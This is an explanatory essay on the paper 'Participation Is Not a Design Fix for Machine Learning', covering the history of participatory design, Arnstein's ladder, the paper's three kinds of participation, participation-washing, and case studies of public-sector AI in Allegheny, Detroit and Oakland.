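# "Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" (Sloane, Moss, Awomolo and Forlano): the argument and its use in judging AI labs' public-input projects

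## What is the paper, and what was it responding to?

"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" is a short critical paper about inviting people outside a technical team to help shape machine-learning systems. Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano first posted it in July 2020. They argue that these invitations can give a system legitimacy while the people who take part gain little or no power over it, a danger they call "participation-washing". They add that the field already depends on a great deal of participation that it does not acknowledge or pay for.

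In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from patterns in examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses not decided in advance. The paper mostly concerns narrower systems, such as image classifiers and traffic prediction.

At least three of the authors are social scientists. Sloane is a sociologist who studies AI design, use and policy, and now teaches at the University of Virginia, according to its School of Data Science. Public Books lists Moss as an anthropologist of AI and computing at Intel Labs. Forlano, a design researcher at Northeastern University, uses participatory workshops in her research, so the critique comes partly from someone who practises the method. Awomolo was at Temple University in 2020 and at the software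 company Workday in 2022.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) posted *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* to the preprint server arXiv on 7 July 2020 and a third version on 12 August. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) is a six-page revision with the same title, written for EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms that met in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2022. The abstract grew from two sentences to a long paragraph, which names three kinds of participation (as work, as consultation and as justice) and proposes a database of failed participation projects. Sloane also made the case to a wider audience in a 2020 magazine article.

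The paper is a conceptual critique, with no experiment or dataset. The authors sort kinds of participation, illustrate them with other people's research and reason from there. They describe how participation goes wrong but do not estimate how often. In neither version do they discuss the exercises in which Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public how their models should behave, so applying the argument to those exercises goes beyond what they wrote.

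### The 2020 workshop

The immediate occasion for the paper was an online workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2020. The paper's first version quotes the workshop's call for papers. In *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, the organisers, Kulynych, Madras and colleagues (2020), started from an imbalance of power. They wrote that recommender systems shape what their users want, that people whom a model classifies often cannot contest the result, and that the data models need comes from the labour and lost privacy of many people who have no say in the design. The organisers wanted systems that were more "democratic, cooperative, and participatory".

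The workshop's organisers had already said that they hoped to get past mere tools for participation, towards "a redesign of power dynamics". Sloane and colleagues disagree with them more about the remedy than about this aim. The organisers asked for new technical formulations, for instance in mechanism design (the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision), though they also welcomed qualitative studies, audits and ways of protesting against a system from outside. Sloane and colleagues call the aim of more participatory systems "an honorable goal", but they doubt that a method of design, the "design fix" of the title, can repair harms whose causes they take to be structural.

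The shared aim grew out of several years of research on unequal harm. Sloane and colleagues cite some of it, including Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's measurements of how accuracy differs between groups in commercial software that classifies faces by gender, and Virginia Eubanks's book on automated systems that profile and punish the poor. They also cite a study that found the analogy in its title, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker," in word embeddings (the lists of numbers a program uses to represent words). In an invited talk at the workshop, a researcher described an audit of Facebook that used the platform's tools for advertisers. The researcher reported that Facebook delivered different job advertisements to men and women, and to white and Black users, even when the advertiser had targeted everyone. This research establishes the problem but doesn't test whether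 participation would have prevented the harm. The paper's conclusion about what follows from it differs from the workshop's.

### Where participatory design came from

The word "participatory" had a long history before machine learning adopted it. Participatory design is a tradition in which the people who will use a technology help to design it. Kuhn and Winograd's *Participatory Design* (1996) traces it to Norway in the early 1970s, where the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metalworkers Union to give its members more influence over the computer systems entering their workplaces. According to Bjerknes and Bratteteig's *User Participation* (1994), the union had decided on the project at its annual meeting in 1970. This first landmark of participatory design produced very little software, but it gave the union bargaining power in the form of textbooks, training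 programmes and agreements on technology.

DEMOS, a Swedish successor, shows how this worked in practice. Workers at a locomotive repair shop were unhappy with a computer-based planning system, at first because of the time it allotted to each task. After going through the system with researchers, they decided that the real problem was its assumptions that work could be deskilled and that planning belonged to management alone. The union then ran its own investigation of production planning, found serious problems in how materials and jobs were organised, and drew up principles to use in bargaining with management.

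UTOPIA, which began in 1981, was an attempt to build an alternative technology for laying out newspaper pages. Formal system descriptions proved too abstract for the graphic workers, so the designers made mock-ups, with paper boxes for the mouse and the laser printer, and the workers used them to show how they would do the job. Newspapers tested the system, but accounts differ on what happened next. Kuhn and Winograd report that a company eventually bought it, while Bjerknes and Bratteteig report that the vendor ran short of capital and the system never went into use.

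These projects depended on power that the workers already had. According to Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2011), UTOPIA had the support of unions representing some 120,000 graphic workers, a 1976 Swedish law on employees' right to take part in company decisions, and a public research centre funded by a wage tax on employers. Kuhn and Winograd similarly write that, in the early movement as a whole, labour agreements guaranteed workers' representatives significant control over the outcome. A technology company that holds a workshop with members of the public can borrow the mock-ups and the games, but this does not give the participants a union to negotiate for them.

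Gro Bjerknes and Tone Bratteteig, who had worked in this tradition themselves, concluded in 1994 that user participation had done little for democracy at work, even with such backing. UTOPIA served one skilled and well-organised group. The newspapers also employed typists, mostly women, whose jobs depended on journalists not using computers, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig found it hard to see how the agreements the project approved benefited these women. They also noticed that later projects drifted towards harmonious sessions between designers and users, cut off from the rest of the organisation. If nobody with authority was willing to carry out the changes, they argued, the participants had enjoyed a nice experiment and the democratic ideal became an illusion. Sloane and colleagues made a similar complaint about machine learning twenty-six years later.

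The tradition is also divided over what participation should produce. Sloane and colleagues describe one strand in which stakeholders deliberate to reach consensus, and another that values friction and open disagreement. The second draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who calls her view of democracy "agonistic". *Participatory design and "democratizing innovation"* (Björgvinsson, Ehn and Hillgren, 2010) explains the aim as turning enemies into adversaries, who still oppose one another but accept the other side's view as legitimate.

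Sloane and colleagues associate the search for consensus with Europe's social democracies and the preference for conflict with "other approaches". The early history does not fit that division well. Pelle Ehn, who led UTOPIA, and his co-authors consider the agonistic view very much in line with the first Scandinavian projects. Bjerknes and Bratteteig's account supports this: the DEMOS researchers assumed that nobody could resolve the conflict between workers and employers, and proposed a model of negotiation to contain it. The distinction matters in practice because a procedure designed to find agreement has to deal somehow with people who still disagree at the end, and the easiest way is to leave them out of the result.

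### Hollow participation in other fields

By 2020 participation had spread far beyond the unions, and Sloane and colleagues thought that other fields had already shown how it becomes hollow. In international development, they write, powerful agencies secure local communities' "participation" by manufacturing consent, within global power relations that go back to colonialism. Companies invite users to "co-creation" sessions to collect ideas for new products. Philanthropic organisations challenge the public to help define or solve "wicked problems", a planner's term for social problems too tangled to have an agreed definition. In architecture and urban design, stakeholder consultations often legitimise unjust plans, while design aimed at profit and scale discounts what users need.

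The paper lists all four examples in one sentence and supports them unevenly. It cites sources only for the development and urban-design examples, and both urban-design sources are earlier articles by Sloane. The corporate example has some independent support, since Björgvinsson and colleagues complained in 2010 that many co-creation schemes treat users as people to sample, or bring them in only to find out what they need. The paper gives no evidence for the philanthropy example. The list therefore gives readers who don't already distrust such exercises little reason to change their minds.

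The motives behind participation make the pattern more plausible than the list does. Bjerknes and Bratteteig recall three reasons that two Scandinavian researchers gave in 1977 for involving users in design: to improve the knowledge that goes into a system, to give people realistic expectations and lower their resistance to change, and to make the workplace more democratic. An organisation can get the first two benefits without giving up any control. Sloane and colleagues observe that designers have used participatory methods where they expected the public to resist or doubt a product, and that development agencies saw participation as a way of overcoming local resistance to their schemes. Sponsors can achieve these aims without letting participants change any decisions.

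### Arnstein's ladder

Urban planners already had a vocabulary for this in the 1960s. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for renewing poor neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) defined citizen participation as citizen power. She wrote that participation without a redistribution of power lets officials claim they considered all sides while only some benefit. She ranked types of participation on a ladder of eight rungs, by how much power citizens have over the final plan.

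| Rung | Band | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Citizens manage the programme |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Citizens hold most of the decision-making seats |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Citizens negotiate and trade with officials |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Citizens advise; officials keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing |
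| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials tell citizens what they plan |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials set out to "cure" the participants |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Citizens sit on rubber-stamp committees |

"Tokenism", the middle band, is the part of the ladder most relevant to consultation by companies. People on these rungs may hear and be heard, but they cannot make anyone act on what they said. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where officials presented 300 residents with a grant proposal they had no part in writing. When the residents objected, the officials called for a show of hands on each component, starting with who favoured a health clinic. An observer compared the vote to asking who favours motherhood.

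Arnstein also criticizes surveys. Poor mothers repeatedly told interviewers that they most wanted small playgrounds, and the surveys recorded this as their priority. Most of them didn't know what else was available and assumed that a small request had the best chance. Arnstein suggests that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. So when someone else has set the options, an accurate record of what people said can still be a poor guide to what they would choose.

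Arnstein wrote that consultation can be a legitimate step when officials combine it with other forms of participation, and she gave a case in which it changed a plan. Planners in Denver had assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood instead. Arnstein also acknowledged that her ladder was crude. She noted that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, that there might be 150 rungs in reality, and that the ladder leaves out obstacles to real participation, such as racism among officials and the difficulty of organising a group that represents its neighbourhood.

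Sloane and colleagues do not cite Arnstein in either the 2020 or the 2022 version of the paper, but later writers have connected their work to hers. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, discusses "participation washing" alongside Arnstein's ladder and places most participatory AI on the rungs of informing and consultation.

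The comparison with Arnstein's ladder works well for consultation. Both schemes use that term, and both identify the same weakness, which is that whoever asks the questions still makes the decision. The comparison works less well for the paper's wider claim. Arnstein ranked arrangements in which officials at least addressed people as participants. Much of what Sloane and colleagues count as participation comes from people whose photographs or clicks went into a training set without anyone asking them. Arnstein also gave work no rung of its own, and remarked that a programme could employ poor residents at any of the eight rungs, for good reasons or bad.

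## What are the three kinds of participation, and when does one become participation-washing?

Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes anyone who contributes the data, labels, clicks or repairs that a machine-learning system depends on, often without consent, credit or pay. People whose photographs end up in training data are one example. Consultation and justice are closer to what most people mean by participation.

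### Participation as work

The main example is ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs that laid the foundations for modern image recognition. Researchers gathered the photographs, taken by hundreds of thousands of people, from the open web. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks, then labelled them. More than 49,000 of these workers, in 167 countries, helped to filter and check roughly 14 million images, according to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022). Sloane and colleagues count both the photographers and the labellers as participants in every application built on a model trained with ImageNet.

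Ordinary users contribute too. Someone who picks out photographs in a reCAPTCHA, the test websites use to tell people from bots, is labelling data. People who use Google Maps produce the movement data behind its traffic predictions, usually without thinking about it. Content moderators do work that users may credit to AI, and some apps that advertise AI rely on people to transcribe photographs of paper receipts.

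Sloane and colleagues complain that all this work often happens without consent or acknowledgement and "remains uncompensated". That overstates the case, since Mechanical Turk workers and content moderators are paid, even if badly. Sloane's magazine article, which ETV Bharat republished as *Participation-washing could be the next dangerous fad in machine learning* (2020), was more careful, saying only that much of the work isn't properly compensated. The category also groups a moderator on low wages with a driver who has no idea that a map is recording the journey, though their grievances are different.

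In 2022 Sloane and colleagues added the case of Google contractors who collected selfies from members of minority groups after critics pointed out that large image datasets were demographically unbalanced. The contractors offered nominal rewards for signed consent forms. The authors object that people in such schemes are often in no position to refuse the money, and often receive partial or deceptive information. The addition matters because the participants had no power over the terms, even though the scheme formally included consent and pay, both of which the authors recommend.

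### Participation as consultation

In consultation, designers ask stakeholders for their views through short, episodic projects but make the decisions themselves. It is most common in architecture, urban planning, large foundations and corporations, and usually takes the form of a workshop, a hackathon or a website that collects ideas. Sloane and colleagues acknowledge that a workshop can help experts learn what a particular place needs.

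Sloane et al. name three weaknesses. First, organisers often find a long-term partnership impossible, unnecessary or too expensive, partly because of concerns about intellectual property. Without a lasting commitment, the procedure itself can build in existing inequalities. Second, experts often don't know how to run an effective process or whom to invite. Third, when a city requires a workshop before approving a project, the workshop can become performative, with experts ignoring participants' recommendations.

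The permit example comes closest to showing how participation-washing works. Because the city requires a workshop for the permit, a developer has a reason to hold one even without wanting to learn from it, and the workshop meets the requirement whether or not the plan changes.

### Participation as justice

Participation as justice means long-term partnership with affected people, aimed at the structural causes of harm. Everyone involved works closely together and communicates often. Sloane and colleagues call this "designing with" people, and they class participation as work and participation as consultation as "designing for" people.

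Sloane and her co-authors list several traditions under participation as justice. In participatory action research, researchers and participants study a problem and act on it together, so that the participants gain more control over their own lives. Design justice puts marginalised groups at the centre of the design process and aims to dismantle the systems that disadvantage them, including white supremacy and capitalism. The list also includes activism, such as a Brooklyn tenants' association's successful fight against its landlord's plan for facial recognition. The tenants are an odd fit for a definition based on partnership with designers, because they got what they wanted by stopping the system.

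The definition of participation as justice changed between versions. In 2020 Sloane and colleagues wrote that trust needs ongoing relationships based on "mutual benefit, reciprocity, equity and justice", which is partly circular because it uses justice to define justice. In 2022 they wrote instead that designers seek these partnerships to address structural problems that lead to harm, for example by creating mechanisms for recourse (ways to challenge a system or obtain a remedy). This is an improvement because an outsider can check whether an appeals procedure exists, but neither definition requires that participants be able to decide anything. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Suresh, Tseng and colleagues give a summary that is clearer and more demanding than the original, describing participation as justice as a relationship in which communities "co-determine if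 and how a model should be built".

### One hospital tool under all three kinds

Neither version of the paper uses a single system to illustrate all three kinds of participation, so this table uses imaginary arrangements for a hospital tool that predicts sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. Sloane mentions such a tool in the article that ETV Bharat republished, and asks whether designers of clinical systems should consult only doctors, or nurses and patients as well.

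| Kind | What nurses and patients do | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Patients' past records train the model; nurses check its alerts and chase doctors to act on them | Nothing about the tool |
| Consultation | Nurses and former patients attend two focus groups on when alerts should sound | What to recommend; the hospital sets the alert level and decides whether to launch |
| Justice | Nurses and patients sit on a permanent board with the developers, with paid time and access to the error data | Jointly with the hospital, whether it needs the tool, what counts as harm and when to switch it off |

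The first row resembles what happened when Duke University's hospital system introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how the tool disrupted working relationships, which people had to repair before the tool could work as intended. Rapid response nurses did much of this repair, drawing on what they knew of the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*.

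The consultation row also has a real parallel. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* describes a project to develop an AI camera that monitors patients. The team included a research nurse and held focus groups and interviews with ward nurses. The nurses expected the camera to catch deterioration earlier, but they warned that it could reduce personal contact, which benefits patients and which nurses rely on for clinical reasoning. The study reports that involving the nurses had significant results for the camera's further development and the developers' attitudes, so consultation can be useful even when the people consulted have no vote.

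### What counts as participation-washing?

Sloane and colleagues warn against participation-washing in both versions of the paper but never define it. Sloane's article comes closest to a definition when it warns about a fad "used to legitimize injustice". Later writers have defined the term in different ways.

Birhane and colleagues apply the term "participation-washing" to efforts that organisers wrongly label as participation, carry out weakly, or use to co-opt participants' voices for aims already settled. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) uses it for methods that benefit designers at the participants' expense and manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies it when stakeholders are invited to take part without real decision-making power or follow-through. A related term, "pseudo-participation", comes from *The Design of Pseudo-Participation* (Palacin,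 Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020), where it means an illusion of participation in which people have no agency over decisions or the agenda.

Whether a real project counts as participation-washing depends on the definition. For Birhane and colleagues, weak execution is enough, so a sincere but badly run workshop counts. Under the wording in *The Right to AI*, almost any consultation could count. A more useful test is whether the people taking part have little or no power over the result and the organiser presents the process as participatory anyway. By this test, a company that quietly trains a model on people's clicks may be exploiting them, but it isn't participation-washing unless it calls them collaborators. A hospital that asks nurses for advice on alert times and tells them managers will decide isn't participation-washing either, because it is consulting them honestly.

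Birhane and colleagues see more promise in participation than Sloane and colleagues do, and want it to grow. Six of the seven worked at Google or DeepMind at the time. One of their examples is Masakhane, a community of more than 400 people in over 20 countries who built translation benchmarks for African languages. Members moved freely between roles and voted on meeting agendas. Birhane and colleagues warn that even in this case, companies could take the data and profit from it without helping the community. They also argue that participation organised by private companies cannot replace democratic politics, even when it is well run.

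Outsiders can't see an organiser's intentions, so they need signs they can check. Before the event, the organiser can state which decisions are still open and who will make them. Afterwards, it can publish what people recommended, what it did in response and why it rejected the rest. An unchanged plan doesn't prove participation-washing, since participants may have liked it or disagreed among themselves. Even if the plan changed, participants may have had no influence, because the organiser may have picked out the suggestions it already favoured. Outsiders can learn most from cases where participants want something the organiser doesn't, especially when they don't want the system built.

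*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) turns some of these signs into a technical specification, the Participation Ledger. The ledger would link each contribution, such as a report of harm, to a specific change in an AI system and to a test that reviewers could rerun on later versions to check whether the change was still in place. Community representatives could hold vouchers that let them pause or restrict some of the system's functions, and people whose tests kept catching faults could earn continuing credit or pay. Mushkani based the design on documents about four urban AI projects. These documents mostly described participation in narrative form and rarely linked contributions to changes. So far Mushkani has checked the data format, but not whether the ledger gives anyone more influence.

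### Can people participate without knowing it?

Participation as work includes people who don't know they are contributing. Sloane and colleagues defend this by comparing machine learning with participatory research. They argue that both bring developers close to the details of people's lives, and that using the same word for both draws attention to the developers' power and to what they owe in return. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes technology companies, takes the same view in its *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement*, which define participation as "any direct or indirect contribution" to creating, deploying or sustaining an AI system. Citing Sloane and colleagues, the coalition concludes that developers should ask for consent, let people opt out and offer them compensation.

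Birhane and colleagues disagree: "To participate, requires knowing that one is participating." They also caution against confusing participation with consultation or labour, which would rule out two of the three kinds. Suresh and colleagues are sympathetic to the paper, but they exclude the generic use of human-generated data from their analysis of participation in foundation models, calling it "nominal and extractive". They focus on methods that are meant to give people more agency or are specific to such models.

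The narrower definition seems better for judging participation-washing. The unpaid labour is real, but "labour" already describes it, and the wider definition would let a search engine truthfully claim billions of participants. The remedies also differ, since a photographer paid for a picture in ImageNet would still have no say in what developers built with it.

One project can involve all three kinds of participation, because work refers to what people contribute, consultation to how organisers ask them, and justice to what the partnership is for. The kinds therefore do not form a scale, although Suresh and colleagues call them a "gradation" and compare them with Arnstein's ladder. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. The annotation resembled what Mechanical Turk workers did for ImageNet, but the Māori community kept control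 of the recordings, refused to share them with companies and insisted that any technology built from them primarily benefit Māori people. For this reason, Birhane and colleagues treat the project as a model of reciprocity.

### Allegheny, Detroit and Oakland

Sloane and colleagues added in 2022 that public agencies could have the same problems with justice as companies. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) use the idea of a "legibility trap" to try to explain why participation so rarely changes public-sector systems. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it fixes the categories for recording participation before anyone speaks. The objections that would constrain it most, such as a demand not to deploy a system at all, don't fit these categories and go unrecorded. This can happen even if nobody acts in bad faith. The idea draws on James Scott's work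 on how states simplify society to administer it.

Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and hearing records, on three American cases. In each document they noted who speaks, what words describe the community's input, how the agency justifies its decisions, where community voices appear and which known objections are missing. Both authors coded every document and settled differences by discussion, but they did not report a reliability statistic.

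In 2016, officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's hotline. In its FAQ, the county calls community engagement a priority and counts six meetings about the project. The evaluation names staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as stakeholders. The families whose data the tool uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents, and none of the documents records the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of maltreatment.

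The evidence for that missing objection is weaker than the study's description of its method would suggest. Pandey and Saxena write that they included one community-produced document for each case, but their list has none for Allegheny. They take the objection from academic research with affected families, published in 2019. Vaithianathan, who co-wrote that research, had also written the county's report on developing the tool, so the objection did reach the designers, but only after the launch.

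Detroit's police acquired facial recognition under a 2017 contract, without public input or the city council's approval. When the council considered extending the contract in 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty testified that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. One councilmember answered that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council voted for the extension. Pandey and Saxena argue that the deliberation turned a charge of structural racism into one preference among others. Their source for the meeting is a report by radio station WDET, which shows that the council heard the opposition and extended the contract anyway, but not how the city's own records filtered the testimony. A 2021 ordinance then required a hearing and a council vote before the city deployed new surveillance technology, except in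 emergencies, as defined by the police.

Oakland is the partial exception. After residents organised against a surveillance centre at the port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under a later ordinance, the council must approve any surveillance technology before the city acquires it, after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute the difference to four conditions: a power to refuse that existed before any particular consultation, a review body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and annual reporting.

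The commission only advises, so only elected councillors can issue a binding refusal. Even this arrangement depended on the police complying. A 2021 lawsuit contended that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the commission had requested, and the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue them.

Three cases chosen to illustrate a mechanism can't show how common it is. But Pandey and Saxena say their argument would be refuted by a single case in which a well-designed process made officials accountable to a community for a deployed public AI system without outside legal authority. They found none in the literature they reviewed. Their argument also applies to Mushkani's ledger, because even a more detailed record won't include a refusal if the form has no place for one. The vouchers come closer to Oakland's power to say no, but they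 work only within limits that the adopting organisation accepts, whereas Oakland's police did not get to choose their limits.

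## Why do the authors think participation does not scale, and are they right?

Sloane and colleagues think participation scales badly because it is specific to a place and a group of people, while machine-learning companies make money by using one product in many places. Repeating the participation in each place would use up the savings from reusing the product. They made this cost argument in 2020 and kept it in 2022, when they added the much stronger claim that participation in machine learning is "necessarily extractive". The cost argument is mostly right, but they give little support for the stronger claim.

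### The cost argument

In numbered form, the cost argument runs as follows:

1. A machine-learning product makes money when its owner can use it in new settings without a matching rise in costs.
2. The data that trained it, and the advice people gave about it, fit the setting they came from.
3. Each new setting therefore calls for fresh participation, such as new data, corrections and consultation.
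4. Fresh participation costs money, which the company expected to save by reusing the product.
5. So companies tend to consult early, if at all, and the value of that consultation thins out as the product spreads.

Suppose a proper consultation about a sepsis tool costs $100,000 per hospital (an invented figure). A developer that consults at one hospital and sells the tool to 100 spends an average of $1,000 per hospital on consultation. Consulting at all of them would cost $10 million. If the developer consults at only one, staff and patients at the other 99 get alerts that people at a different hospital helped to set.

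Participation as work continues in those 99 hospitals. Sloane and colleagues point out that when a product reaches a new setting, its users often supply the missing information or put up with the errors. So the developer still benefits from this unpaid participation after dropping the kind it has to pay for.

The second step combines a claim about data with a claim about advice, and the claim about data is now the weaker of the two. Developers who start from a foundation model don't always need a new dataset for a new setting, but nurses at one hospital still can't know how another hospital staffs its night shift or which alerts its doctors ignore.

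There is good evidence that a lack of time and resources limits participation. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the authors. Most projects consulted stakeholders on particular details and left the key design decisions to the researchers. Many researchers wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or resources, and some projects used stand-ins, including algorithms, for the people affected. Since participation was limited even in published research, the profit motive can't fully explain the limits.

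Companies have further reasons to limit participation. Groves and colleagues interviewed industry practitioners about public participation in commercial AI labs for *Going public* (2023). They found that, besides lacking resources, labs had no incentive to be open about using these methods, and practitioners worried about exploiting participants. The labs' piecemeal efforts gave participants no power over decisions.

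### Could participation become cheaper?

Software may make large-scale participation less expensive to organise. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses language models that mediate between people who disagree. Human mediators could compete with the software in groups of up to five, the size used in a 2024 experiment, but nobody could combine a thousand opinions by hand. The main technical limits on a language model are how many people the platform can host and how much text the model can take in at once. Participants would still have to give up their time, and a company could still ignore even an excellent summary of their opinions.

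Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, call the tensions between the two "not irresolvable but contingent". They acknowledge that these tensions arise because companies develop AI centrally and tend to value public input for its usefulness, while participatory projects spread development out and tend to value input for its own sake. But they argue that commercial AI could scale because people invested heavily in its infrastructure, and that participation needs investment of its own.

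Young and colleagues disagree with the 2020 paper less than this suggests. Sloane and colleagues also write that a product can spread while maintaining just partnerships if someone budgets for them. Their cost argument therefore shows that participation at scale is expensive and that companies are unlikely to pay for much of it voluntarily, but not that it is impossible.

Another objection is that a large process can still be a caring one. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, take this point from the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who questions the assumption that technology companies must choose between "care" and "scale". A company can treat a large population with empathy, just as people can be callous in a small meeting. Moats and Ganguly are more doubtful about using one procedure everywhere. They give the example of British hearings on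 nuclear power in the 1970s, which demanded certain kinds of evidence and so sidelined activists whose objection was economic. They describe a "fractal" alternative, proposed by one of the teams OpenAI funded, in which different communities use their own procedures and pass the results to a central process. This could work, but someone would have to pay for all the local procedures, so it doesn't answer the fourth step of the cost argument.

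### Is participation "necessarily extractive"?

In 2022 Sloane and colleagues added a sentence to their discussion of scale, claiming that participation "can be extractive" in individual interactions but is "necessarily extractive at the level of ML design, development, and deployment". They don't define "extractive", but the natural reading is that developers take more value from participants than they give back.

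The claim that participation is *necessarily* extractive needs stronger premises than the cost argument does. The cost argument requires only that participation is expensive, that its results don't transfer well from one setting to another, and that companies avoid spending where they can. These are tendencies, and an unusually conscientious company could be an exception. To support the stronger claim, Sloane and colleagues would need to show that no arrangement could give participants a fair return, however much money or control it offered. They point to the industry's dependence on scale, which gives companies a reason to offer too little but doesn't force them to.

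If the claim that extraction is unavoidable covers all machine learning, the Māori speech project is a counterexample, because the community kept control of its recordings. The authors may mean only the commercial industry, which they discuss in the sentence before. Even then, the claim fits poorly with their advice to ask users for consent and offer them pay, since those measures couldn't make participation fair if extraction were unavoidable. Their evidence supports the more cautious wording in the abstract of the same version, which warns of "possibly exploitative and extractive" involvement.

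### The three recommendations

Sloane and colleagues make one recommendation for each kind of participation. For participation as work, they call for consent, opt-outs and compensation, which Partnership on AI later endorsed. Google Maps or Wikipedia could show people a banner when their behaviour trains a model. Websites could offer an alternative to the reCAPTCHA security test, and apps could stop penalising users who decline to leave reviews. Companies should also support content moderators properly, pay hidden workers fairly and reward users for the effort of fitting a new technology into their lives.

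Consultation should suit its setting. Organisers should keep checking whether they are asking the right people for the right information, let marginalised groups help design the system, and document what they did so that others can learn from it. In her 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, Sloane gives the example of a system for predicting youth and gang violence. Its designers would need to keep reassessing how they use local people's experience, because the setting changes during the project.

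The authors say participation as justice should be "genuine and long term", with open processes and knowledge that flows both ways. They concede that this is difficult when a company keeps its design secret. They also warn companies against adopting the language of design justice without practicing it, and ask them to be open about how much work it takes to maintain a partnership. They want developers to value things besides money. They note that entrepreneurs describe a product's future to investors in detail, and they ask how much imagination goes into the future of the communities the product is for.

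The authors' own argument weakens some of their recommendations more than others. A company can write one consent banner and show it to a billion people, so parts of the first recommendation scale easily. Local consultation and long-term partnership are expenses that, according to the cost argument, companies try to avoid. Sloane and colleagues tell companies to pay for both anyway, but offer no mechanism to make them do so.

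### The database of failures

The authors also propose a searchable database of design projects that went wrong, especially those in which participation failed. It would cover every sector, link each case to structural problems such as racial or class inequality, and record the people designers left out and those who refused to be counted. Sloane and colleagues hope designers in one field could then recognise mistakes already made in another.

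Nobody appears to have built a database of failed participation projects. Sloane's lab at the University of Virginia launched a database in 2025, but it covers AI tools for recruiting (The Cavalier Daily, *U.Va.’s Sloane Lab explores how AI is used in the hiring process*, 2025). Mozilla's *AI Intersections Database* is closer, since it links documented effects of AI to areas of social justice and lists organisations working on them, but it doesn't collect failed participation projects. The gap still bothers people in the field. *Lessons learned from Participatory Design in Digital Civic Initiatives* (Cardoso, Rüller and colleagues, 2024) proposed a workshop because designers rarely examine their failures together.

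Sloane's article names one candidate for the database, Sidewalk Labs' waterfront project in Toronto. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a high-tech neighbourhood there and abandoned it in May 2020. Sloane mentions the project only in passing and doesn't explain what failed, so an editor of the database would have to decide. If a company consults residents badly and then drops its plan, the consultation has failed, but residents who opposed the plan may be delighted. A collection of failures also couldn't show how often participation fails, because it would leave out the successes. It would be more useful for learning how participation goes wrong than for testing the authors' claim that it usually does.

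### Can a company's product be just?

Sloane and colleagues recommend participation as justice but doubt that companies can achieve it. They wrote in 2020 that design justice in a corporate context is almost an oxymoron, and that designing genuinely just machine-learning products "appears impossible". Sloane's article made a broader claim, calling participatory machine learning as a whole "for now, an oxymoron", though "for now" leaves room for change. Sloane also called participation as justice "almost impossible to implement well" under capitalist market structures, rather than impossible.

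The 2022 revision narrowed the claim. The authors now apply "appears impossible" to machine-learning systems "in corporate environments", and call the logic behind those systems "often oppressive" where they had written "oppressive". They address parts of their recommendation to companies, and they added in the same revision that the same can happen in public agencies. This makes it hard to resolve the tension by reading the recommendation as advice for everyone except companies, such as universities, charities and public agencies.

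It makes more sense to read them as describing a condition for participation as justice, which companies won't achieve while they judge products by revenue and keep every decision to themselves. The authors do write that a broader idea of value is needed to "pave the way for design justice". On this reading the paper is consistent but incomplete, because the three recommendations leave out the changes that matter most, to the law and to who owns the technology.

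### Foundation models and the participatory ceiling

Sloane and colleagues had in mind a product that starts in one setting and moves to others. A foundation model isn't built for a particular setting to begin with, and Suresh and colleagues argue that this makes meaningful participation even harder. They describe a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much affected communities can shape a model intended for almost any use.

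Corporate control is part of the explanation. Companies answer to shareholders, and large technology firms have insisted that they aren't liable for what individuals do with their products. Working with advocacy groups also exposes a firm to public criticism and to regulators, so it has little to gain from sharing decisions.

The rest of the explanation would still hold if a university, a government or an open-source community ran the model. Participation draws on local knowledge, and a universal model gives people little to apply that knowledge to. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high-school teacher who must decide whether "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions" matters more in a language model. That teacher could say much more about the risks of a particular tutoring tool in the classroom.

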